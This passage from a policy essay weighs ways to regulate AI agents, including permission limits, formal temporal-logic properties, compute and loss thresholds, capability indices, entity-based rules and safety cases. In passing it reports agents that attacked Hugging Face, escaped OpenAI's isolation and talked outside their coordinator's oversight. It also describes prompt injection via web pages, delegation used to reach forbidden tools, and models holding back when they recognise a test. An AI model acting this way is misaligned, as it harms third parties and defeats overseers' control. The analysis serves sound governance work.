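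Whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk is unsettled. Hacker and Holweg argue that it doesn't until someone puts it to a high-risk use. The Act has a rule for systems that become high-risk in this way, which would be pointless if all general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a month after their paper, take the opposite approach. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer isn't enough where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final version keeps this approach, many general-purpose coordinators will come under the strictest rules by default, though an agent sold only to maintain servers probably still won't.

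Oversight of the coordinator also fails if agents communicate without it, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

### What rules for agents look like

Most rules proposed for agents concern what the surrounding software allows the model to do. A limit on permissions, for example, determines which systems, data and tools an agent can reach. Nannini and colleagues emphasise that providers should enforce such limits outside the generative model. An instruction such as "scan only our server" is text for the model to interpret, and a hidden instruction on a web page may override it. An access control in the surrounding software or the network can block scans of other servers whatever the model decides.

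An approval rule makes the agent wait for a person before it does something irreversible. This addresses the stop-button problem because the person can act before the damage is done. Someone other than the agent has to decide which actions need approval, since leaving that to the agent would defeat the purpose. For contracts, Hacker and Holweg propose a statutory list of deals that no agent may conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. It might include selling a company's core assets or making commitments above €1 million. A short list also helps the people who give approval, because an administrator who has to approve 200 steps a night will soon stop reading them. Constant approval also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

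The Act already requires logs for high-risk systems, which let people reconstruct what happened. But Hacker and Holweg doubt that providers can record every step of an agent's decision-making, and worry about the storage and energy this would take. A log of only external actions would be much smaller. In the server example, it would contain each command and the address that received it. That would be enough to show that the agent scanned a stranger's server, though perhaps not why.

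An agent may also need an identity that outsiders can check. A stranger whose server an agent scans sees only an unfamiliar address. If each command carried a verified identifier, the stranger would know whom to call. Hacker and Holweg would also have agents declare what they are authorized to do, through a "traffic light" for people and machine-readable credentials for other agents. They apply this to a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Under their scheme, the chatbot would have declared that it could sell tickets but not grant discounts, and any discount it promised would have been void. This makes an agent's authority clearer, but it would have protected the airline at the customer's expense.

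*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a trick in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool uses it by proxy, by giving an innocent-sounding task to another agent that has access. Rules for delegation address this trick. A simple one is that an agent doing a delegated task has no more authority than the agent that delegated it.

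Several public documents recommend controls of this kind, but they are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and set checkpoints where a person must give approval. The University of California, Berkeley, has a risk-management profile for agents that builds on the general AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is also working on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions, but its guidance doesn't bind private companies unless a law or contract adopts it. Senator Mark Warner's bill on agents would have legal force only if Congress enacted it. These documents could still influence a court's decision on whether a company took reasonable care.

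### One rule in symbols

Rules about permissions have an advantage over refusal rates: engineers can state them precisely enough to prove that a design obeys them. Allegrini and colleagues describe a "host agent" that receives a request, splits it into subtasks, and sends them to other agents and tools through a communication layer. They specify 30 properties that such a system should have, using temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. One of the properties, HP9, is:

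AG( CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE) )

The formula means that the host agent never calls an external entity that hasn't passed validation. CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) is true when the communication layer calls an external entity EE, such as a tool or another agent, using the protocol prot and sending the content payload. VM(EE) is true if that entity has passed the system's validation module, which checks its data format and behaviour, among other things. The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be too. A stands for every possible run of the system, and G for every moment in a run.

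Suppose the coordinator in the server example reads a web page that recommends a faster scanner, and the model decides to use it. The communication layer finds that the scanner hasn't passed validation and doesn't make the call. The formula contains no term for the model, so it holds however capable the model is, even if the model is deceived or the company replaces it. A refusal rate doesn't have this advantage. But the formula holds only if the communication layer performs the check and the agent can't reach tools any other way.

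The formula also makes it easy to see what the guarantee leaves out. The payload appears to the left of the arrow but not to the right, so HP9 doesn't restrict what the agent asks a validated tool to do. If the agent points an approved scanner at a stranger's server, it has complied. A drafter could close this gap with a second condition:

AG( CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE) ∧ Permitted(payload) )

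Here ∧ means "and", and Permitted(payload) is true only if the target's address is on the company's list. A program can easily check an address, but a similar condition for "does not mislead the customer" would be much harder to write.

Validation is another weak point. The formula relies on a module, VM, to determine whether an outside agent will behave safely, which is one of the hardest questions in the field, and Allegrini and colleagues assume that the module works correctly. A tool that changed after passing validation might still count as validated. The formula also doesn't cover calls that bypass the communication layer, so if agents find another channel, HP9 can remain true no matter what they do there.

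A related property, HP10, requires that no subtask start until every subtask it depends on is complete. An engineer could use this to enforce approval by making "delete the old database" depend on "administrator approves". But in this design the language model plans the subtasks, and HP10 doesn't require the plan to include the approval, so the guarantee depends on the model again unless ordinary code inserts that step. Allegrini and colleagues also leave deriving such formal models automatically from a product's code for future work, so they offer a specification that real systems may or may not meet.

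### Would "agent" date as quickly as "model"?

A legal definition of agents could soon be out of date because, as the Commission points out, the distinction between agents and other AI is still changing. This is also an argument against separate rules, and Nannini and colleagues think it is why legislators left agents undefined.

Hacker and Holweg's own paper gives two conflicting tests for what counts as an agent. Under the first, a workflow runs only when a user prompts it, whereas an agent acts without specific permission or instigation. The server software is then a workflow, because it starts when the administrator types a request. Under the second, an agent acts on its own initiative once it has an initial prompt, so the same software is an agent. A company that wanted to avoid a law on agents would choose the first test.

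The best reply is to regulate actions, in line with Nannini and colleagues' inventory. A rule for "software that can send commands to computers its user does not own" doesn't need a definition of an agent, and it applies to workflows too. Lists of actions will also need updating, but probably less often, because people were deleting data, moving money and breaking into computers long before language models existed.

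### Would separate rules duplicate existing duties?

The other main objection is that companies already have too many overlapping duties. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act alongside eight other EU legislative instruments, and their compliance plan for an agent provider has twelve steps. Hacker and Holweg worry that another layer of duties would most burden the many small firms that build agents on commercial models. If the model's provider has already assessed a risk, a second assessment by the agent's builder may add paperwork without improving safety much.

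This objection is persuasive for high-risk agents. The Act already requires logs, oversight and risk management for them, but their providers lack an explanation of how to comply. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for technical standards and AI Office guidance that address agents explicitly, which would add detail to existing duties without creating a separate set for agents.

The objection is weaker for agents that aren't high-risk. A firm that builds a server-maintenance agent has few duties under the AI Act that new rules could duplicate. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may cover the agent if the firm sells it as a product. Its main duties apply from December 2027 and are meant mostly to protect a product from attackers, so they are less suited to stopping the product from breaking into someone else's server. The model's provider may have assessed that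 risk, but it doesn't control the agent's permissions. A short list of rules for dangerous actions would fill this gap without much overlap, and a small firm could follow it more easily than a full risk-management regime.

### The running example as a rule for agents

A drafter who took this view could replace the invented requirement on refusals with this: "The agent can send commands only to computers that its deployer has confirmed it may access, and software outside the model blocks all other commands. A person approves any irreversible change. The agent logs every command, and any agent it delegates to has no wider permissions."

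| Part | Original | Rewritten for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | The model | The agent, its tools and any agents it delegates to |
| Trigger | Missing | The ability to send commands to other computers |
| Measure of safety | At least 99% of requests refused | No commands outside the list, and no irreversible change without approval |
| Test | A set of prompts | Attempts to get past the block, including with planted instructions, and inspection of the logs |
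| Responsible party | Missing | The agent's builder for the block and the logs, the deployer for the list and the approvals |

Unlike the version modeled on the Code of Practice, this one has a measure that an outsider can check, because each command either went to a listed computer or didn't. It also gives duties to the two firms that control the agent's permissions, which have none under the Code's safety chapter.

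The rule is narrow, however. It allows the agent to damage the company's own server in ways that someone could reverse at great expense. It also does nothing about criminals who build their own agents and ignore the law, so the model's provider would still need duties concerning misuse.

The block is also software, and the agent in this example is good at finding software flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's isolation. The rule requires the same block for a model that can barely run a scanner and one that discovers new security holes, but a block that reliably contains the first may not contain the second.

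## The view that duties should follow measured capability

Some proposals would make the strength of protections depend on what an agent can do. Their rules take the form "if a system can do X, then protection Y must be in place." Under such a rule, ordinary access controls might be enough for the server agent while it can only run a scanner and look up published flaws. Once the agent can discover new flaws and exploit them without help, its developer would have to isolate it, monitor its commands and protect its parameters from theft. The level of ability at which the stricter protections begin is called a capability threshold.

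### From a proposal to company policy

In 2023, people working on AI safety began to propose standards whose obligations apply once a system meets a condition that tracks how dangerous it is. METR drew up an early version for companies with advice from Paul Christiano and others, as its policy director recounts in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). Under this version, a developer lists the abilities its models could show that it isn't yet prepared to handle safely, along with the protection each would need. If a model shows one of these abilities before the protection is ready, the developer stops advancing capabilities until it is.

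At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies committed to publishing such policies, and by February 2025 up to 20 had signed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the policies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons.

Companies can set very different conditions for triggering a safety duty, as two thresholds for AI research show. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets its threshold at the point where a model helps each of the company's researchers as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets one at the point where use of a model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".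 OpenAI could in principle test for its threshold before putting a model to work, but Google DeepMind can confirm that its threshold has been met only after the acceleration has happened.

The first policies didn't list automated AI research as a danger. Some referred to autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads across the internet and pays for its own computing, perhaps through fraud. Painter came to see automated AI research as the more important turning point. If models can improve their successors, a company can no longer say with confidence what its next systems won't be able to do, such as break into networks.

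### Why the form might outlast an architecture

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds describe what a system can do and don't mention chat, parameters or prompts. A system that can do a research engineer's work meets OpenAI's threshold whether the ability came from a larger training run, a better scaffold or four agents that check one another's code. Advocates of if-then rules therefore expect such rules to need less revision than rules about a kind of product. The "then", or required safeguard, can be just as general. Many companies describe their security levels by the attacker they must keep out, such as a criminal hacking group or a state, and don't specify the technical means.

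Painter also sees a political advantage in if-then rules, because people can agree on them without first settling how fast AI will advance. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away can accept such a rule because they don't expect it to require anything until then. Painter also reports that companies with such policies hire more security and safety staff, since their leaders can see that missing protections might one day delay a product. This is the impression of someone who advises these companies, but the explanation is plausible.

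Capability is hard to measure. Testing directly whether an agent can break into a defended network takes skill and money, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Legislators have mostly relied on quantities that are easier to measure.

### Training compute as the first trigger

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. Compute is a useful trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, an auditor can check it against hardware records, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability.

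Better algorithms erode it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the method behind such estimates: put models on one scale of capability, then separate the gains that came from more compute from those that came from better software. If a given result takes 10^26 operations today, the number needed after t years is

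C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

If the training compute needed to match a model that takes exactly 10^26 operations today falls sixfold a year, it will be about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months, and a developer could then reproduce today's result while staying under both the EU's and California's thresholds. The rate is uncertain, and if compute fell only threefold a year, the figure after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25, still just above the EU's threshold. At either rate, any improvement would take the model below California's threshold of 10^26.

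This calculation concerns developers behind the frontier. One might expect the most advanced developers to spend their efficiency gains on stronger models and stay above the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations weakens that expectation. Its effect on SB 53 depends on how the law counts operations.

SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run and in later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to a clarification on social media, Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages. The figure and the legal threshold therefore measure the same thing, and most of the 2026 Claude models appear to fall outside California's definition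 of a frontier model.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and it requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's wording is compatible with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having exceeded that threshold. If any of them did, Anthropic must still publish a framework, but it must publish a transparency report at release only for models that are themselves above the threshold. A rival that reached the same capabilities through efficiency alone, and never trained a model above the threshold, would have neither duty. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an approach that attaches duties to developers rather than products, but California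 still uses compute to decide which developers are covered.

Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, since leading models use roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Days later, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so the gap between the proposed threshold and the frontier may be much smaller than Sacks supposed. His concern still applies to a threshold that keeps falling. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, legislators would have to divide the threshold by 36 every two years. It would then cover many weak models whose developers had used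 their compute badly.

Compute is still informative. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a very large training run is a good reason to examine the resulting model closely, but a small run no longer justifies skipping that examination.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that takes better algorithms into account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, across a huge collection of documents. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

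L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, which gives the same information on another scale, and lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Loss is a better basis for a threshold than compute because it measures the result of training. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a sixth of the operations, the compute figure falls even though the result is the same. There is also some evidence that loss tracks ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, and that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain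 level. A threshold needs roughly this relationship. However, the study held the training data, tokenization (how text is split into tokens) and architecture fixed, and all three differ between rival companies.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on held-out text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. An acceleration like this would be useful information for a legislator looking for early warning.

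The same data show that loss misses capability gained after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, through RL and the move to models that reason at length before answering. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

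If a regulator in 2023 had set a trigger somewhat below GPT-4's loss, the trigger would have covered GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, but not GPT-5.2. Yet an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't measure advances outside pretraining, and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This is an if-then rule that requires knowledge as the safeguard, and it overlaps with proposals to delay development.

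Kaplan welcomed the data but considers loss better suited to research than to setting a limit. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's objections, a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the second effect as an overhang, a stock of improvements that researchers have discovered but not used. If someone leaked these improvements, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump.

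A company can also game its model's perplexity score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but changing the tokenizer or training objective can also distort the score, and a company might do either for honest reasons.

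Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies, that auditors would probably catch flagrant gaming, and that the first standard would make it easier to add limits on later training. They are less reassuring about reinforcement learning, because they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If that's right, a trigger based only on loss could miss the development it was meant to catch.

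### Measuring the research process

Kaplan is most concerned about AI systems building their successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes metrics that could help people watch for this. They would track how much of a company's AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute.

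Anthropic offers these figures as public information, but a legislator could attach duties to them. For example, once agents do more than a set share of a company's research, an outside body might have to approve the monitoring. One advantage of this trigger over loss is that AI's share of research would rise whether the company had improved its agents through pretraining, RL or better scaffolds, or was simply running more of them, because all of these affect how much of the work they can do.

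Evidence of AI R&D acceleration is also very hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an attempt to do so by outsiders with unusual access. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Google DeepMind's threshold, which uses the phrase "substantially accelerating", requires the same kind of judgement. A rule that depends on this judgement would need an official who can see the confidential evidence, and even that official might not be able to tell whether the company had crossed the threshold.

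### Composite indices

Another approach is to combine many tests into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

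A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistician can fit all the results together to place an old model and a new one on the same scale, even if the two have taken few of the same tests.

An index of this kind does reflect gains from RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincided with developers' turn to reasoning models and RL. The index reflects scaffolds and inference compute only to the extent that the people running the benchmarks use them. If they test a model with a simple scaffold and a small budget, a customer who spends a hundred times as much may get a more capable system than the one they scored. Benchmarks also typically score one system at a time, so the index contains little information about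 what a thousand cooperating agents could do.

A legal threshold also needs a precise number, and the index is imprecise. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If duties began at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether they applied to that model. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal tests, and according to notes on the index titled *Epoch AI*, that version's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A law would have to name one version and one operator, and specify what happens to the threshold when new benchmarks shift the scale.

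The more serious problem is that the score is an average. If a model were ordinary at most things but exceptional at finding security flaws, its overall score would barely reflect that skill.

### Tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) would count how many of three abilities a system has and use that number as its tier. Strong autonomy means performing many-step tasks or complex actions in the world without significant human oversight. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

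| Tier | Condition | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Approval of an assessment that puts a number on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
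| 4 | More than 10^27 training operations, or 10^20 operations a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in tier 1 because it is expert but neither general nor autonomous. The institute placed o3 in tier 2 because it is general and expert. This scheme suits agents better than the other measures do, because autonomy is a property of the whole system. If a firm puts an expert, general model into a scaffold that lets it maintain servers overnight, the system moves from tier 2 to tier 3 without any further training. The second part of the tier 4 condition is also unusual because it counts inference compute. It amounts to about 100,000 chips each performing 10^15 operations a second, so it could cover a very large group of agents if regulators treated the group as one system.

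One drawback is that an agent's tier depends heavily on how "strong" is interpreted, and the requirements rise sharply from one tier to the next. A company could keep an agent in tier 2 by adding a human approval step and arguing that the oversight is now significant. If that argument failed, the company would need a formal proof of controllability, which nobody can currently provide for a system built on a large neural network. The Future of Life Institute expects AI to help write such proofs, and the proof checkers it has in mind are useful for ordinary code. But for the server agent, the proof would have to cover what the model does on networks that nobody has specified. Until someone finds a way to do that, tier 3 is in practice a ban on capable general agents, which the Institute would probably accept.

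### What each measure registers

| Measure | Gains from RL | Scaffolds | Inference compute | Many agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The operations, if the law counts them, but not the gain | No | No | No |
| Pretraining loss | No | No | No | No |
| AI's share of AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mixed with everything else |
| Composite index | Yes | Those the testers use | As much as the testers spend | Rarely |
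| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Yes | Yes, through autonomy | Through the tier 4 limit | Only if the group counts as one system |
| Direct test of a dangerous ability | Yes | Those the testers use | As much as the testers spend | Only if the test includes them |

The measures that are easiest to state as a number reflect the least of what has recently made agents more capable, but they could still serve as a first filter. A low loss, a high index score or a large training run could oblige a company to test the model directly, and the results would determine the protections. The crude measures would then only need to avoid missing dangerous models, and a false alarm would lead to some extra testing rather than a halted product.

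### Dangers nobody has listed

An if-then policy protects only against abilities that someone thought to list as conditions. The first policies left out automated AI research. Companies added it later, which shows that they can repair the lists but also that the lists began with a large gap. The Hugging Face incident suggests another gap. A company might have had a threshold for breaking into networks without asking whether a thousand supposedly isolated agents would find a way to communicate with one another.

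General measures are the usual reply, because they rise whether or not anyone has imagined the particular danger. But they don't show which protection to add. Pachocki lists this detachment from actionable evaluations among the weaknesses of loss. A company that learns its new model scores five points higher on an index can't tell from that whether to improve its biological safeguards or its network isolation. Automated AI research works better as a catch-all threshold, because it is specific enough to test and stands for many dangers at once. Painter also suggests triggers based on how people use a model or on incident reports. For the server agent, the trigger could be two customer reports of commands sent to computers outside the permitted list. A company can set such a trigger without predicting what might go wrong, but it takes effect only after an incident.

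### One model, many abilities

The same model may fail to break into a network when given a single prompt but succeed when given a command line, a memory and a week of computing time. A threshold written for "the model" doesn't account for this difference, so a company can stay below it, without lying, by testing with a weak scaffold. Defenders of if-then rules reply that the threshold should be defined by what a determined user could get the model to do. That definition is right for misuse, but it doesn't specify how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities.

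Showing that a threshold is still out of reach also becomes harder as models improve. Painter describes the usual safety argument under these policies as one of inability, which testers supported by giving the model harder and harder tasks until it failed. METR's RE-Bench used research tasks meant to take a skilled person eight hours, and in early 2025 Painter reported that models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tasks models reliably fail have nearly run out, and suggests using problems that nobody has solved. But failure on an unsolved problem isn't very reassuring, because an agent doesn't need to do original mathematics to break into a badly configured server.

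The safeguards that a threshold requires may also not exist. Painter says that the strictest thresholds may call for security against states, or for arguments about control and alignment that might not be technically possible yet. A company that can't meet these requirements is supposed to stop. Early proposals let a developer continue if it believed that rivals had already made the risk intolerable and that stopping would make it worse, as long as it told the authorities and called for government intervention. That may be the honest course in an emergency, but any company in a close race will be tempted to believe that it faces one.

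### The running example with a capability threshold

In this form, the invented requirement might read: "If a model can break into a well-defended test network without help, using the best scaffold and computing time that $10,000 can buy, its developer may run it as an agent only in an isolated environment that the model has tried and failed to escape. People must monitor its commands as it works, and the developer must secure its parameters against criminal hackers."

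| Part | Original | Rewritten with a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | The model | The model with the strongest scaffold the budget allows |
| Trigger | Missing | A successful break-in to a well-defended test network |
| Measure of safety | At least 99% of requests refused | Isolation that holds against the model, with monitoring and secure parameters |
| Test | A set of prompts | Attacks on the network and on the isolation, repeated when tools or scaffolds improve |
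| Responsible party | Missing | The developer of the model |

The fixed testing budget solves part of the problem with compute thresholds. As algorithms improve, more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, but the same sum of money buys a stronger test each year, so this rule becomes stricter. The rule also requires isolation that holds against the model in question, which the permission rule for agents didn't require. Because it covers any use as an agent, it applies inside the laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began.

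The rule has the same weaknesses as the test that triggers it. It does not cover a model that breaks in with $11,000 of help, and the developer runs the test. A model that recognises the test might hold back, both in attacking the network and in trying to escape its isolation. The rule places no duties on the firm that builds a product on the model, so a legislator would still want the permission rule too.

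The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have met the condition already. For models that capable, the threshold adds no further protection, and safety depends on whether the isolation and monitoring are good enough. The developer can no longer cite a task the model failed as evidence of safety, and has to give some other reason to believe that the isolation and monitoring are adequate.

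## The view that developers should have to argue that their systems are safe

Permission rules and capability thresholds both require a legislator to know in advance which actions or abilities are dangerous. Two other proposals shift more of that work to the developer. Under entity-based regulation, a company has safety duties because it spends heavily on advanced AI, regardless of what it builds. Under a safety-case requirement, a developer must argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. The proposals can be combined, so that entity-based regulation determines which companies must make a safety case.

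### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should mainly target large developers. They object to rules for models partly because the link between compute and capability is weakening, and partly because it is unclear which training operations to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include operations used to generate artificial training data, to run training that crashed and restarted, or to train a model that keeps learning after release. If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, they would also have to decide whether the law covers cheaper models built on that design. US states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

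A law could instead name dangerous properties, such as a robust tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage companies from looking for those properties, because the law would not be triggered if a developer never investigated. The same objection applies to any capability threshold that developers test for themselves.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. The danger might come from combining a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data with a weaker model that has it. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses a threshold.

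Rules for uses have a different problem, which is that they put duties on people who often can't fulfil them. If a model learns to deceive during training, a firm that later installs it has little chance of noticing. Such rules can also apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that under HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered in 2025, a company might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. That is a good argument against broad laws on automated decisions, but a weaker one against rules that cover only a short list of dangerous actions, such as sending commands to a stranger's computer.

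Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on compute. They compare this approach to banking, where US law often regulates the institution because a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring, while a drug that has already reached the pharmacy doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

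This trigger would cover the efficient developers that California's SB 53 can miss, as well as models that a company uses but never sells. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes one such model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic's staff were using heavily by August 2026. A company-level review can examine this kind of use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from agents working inside their companies, but they took part voluntarily.

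A spending trigger is less effective for developers that follow the leaders. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years at the same price per operation. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare small companies and focus scarce regulatory attention on the frontier. That makes sense for dangers that appear there first, but it leaves the small firm that builds the server agent without duties.

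### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Industries such as energy and transport began to use safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of only following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues adapt the method to advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

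| Part | What it settles | Example from Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | The chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million a year |
| Arguments | Why the system meets the objectives | It can't cause such an event even if it tries, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities |
| Evidence | Why a reviewer should believe the arguments | Capability tests, reports from outsiders who attacked the system, and a forecast of later improvements |
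| Scope | Which system and setting the case covers | Online access for anyone with a free account, with an AI assistant that flags misuse to staff |

The argument has to be about outcomes, so a developer must explain what its test results imply about harm. Showing that it used state-of-the-art tests isn't enough, although the EU's Code of Practice comes close to accepting that. The Code already requires a report before a release on why a model's risks are acceptable, which is similar to a safety case. But in a full safety case, Buhl and colleagues would also have the developer justify its own capability thresholds by explaining why a model below them is safe enough.

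The safety case's scope helps the requirement last. In the example, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and for a limited amount of further training. Once improvements exceed those allowances, the case no longer holds and the developer has to write a new one.

### When the system is capable enough to do harm

The example relies on an inability argument, which fails once the model acquires one of the abilities in question. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then argue either that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the system won't use its abilities to cause it.

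For agents or more capable AI, a list of tasks that the system failed is no longer enough to show that it is safe. To support a claim that safeguards work, testers have to attack them with something at least as capable as the system. A claim about how the system tends to act depends on its past behaviour, which may be unrepresentative if the system recognised that it was being tested. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

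### A short safety case for the server agent

Suppose the server agent can now break into unfamiliar systems, so its developer can't use an inability argument. The developer sets the objective that at most one job in 100,000 leads to a command reaching a computer the customer hasn't listed.

It would be expensive to establish this by testing whole jobs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent test jobs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the developer would need about 300,000 jobs without a failure to be 95% confident. An argument can reduce the work by splitting the risk in two:

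P(stray command) = P(agent tries) × P(attempt gets through)

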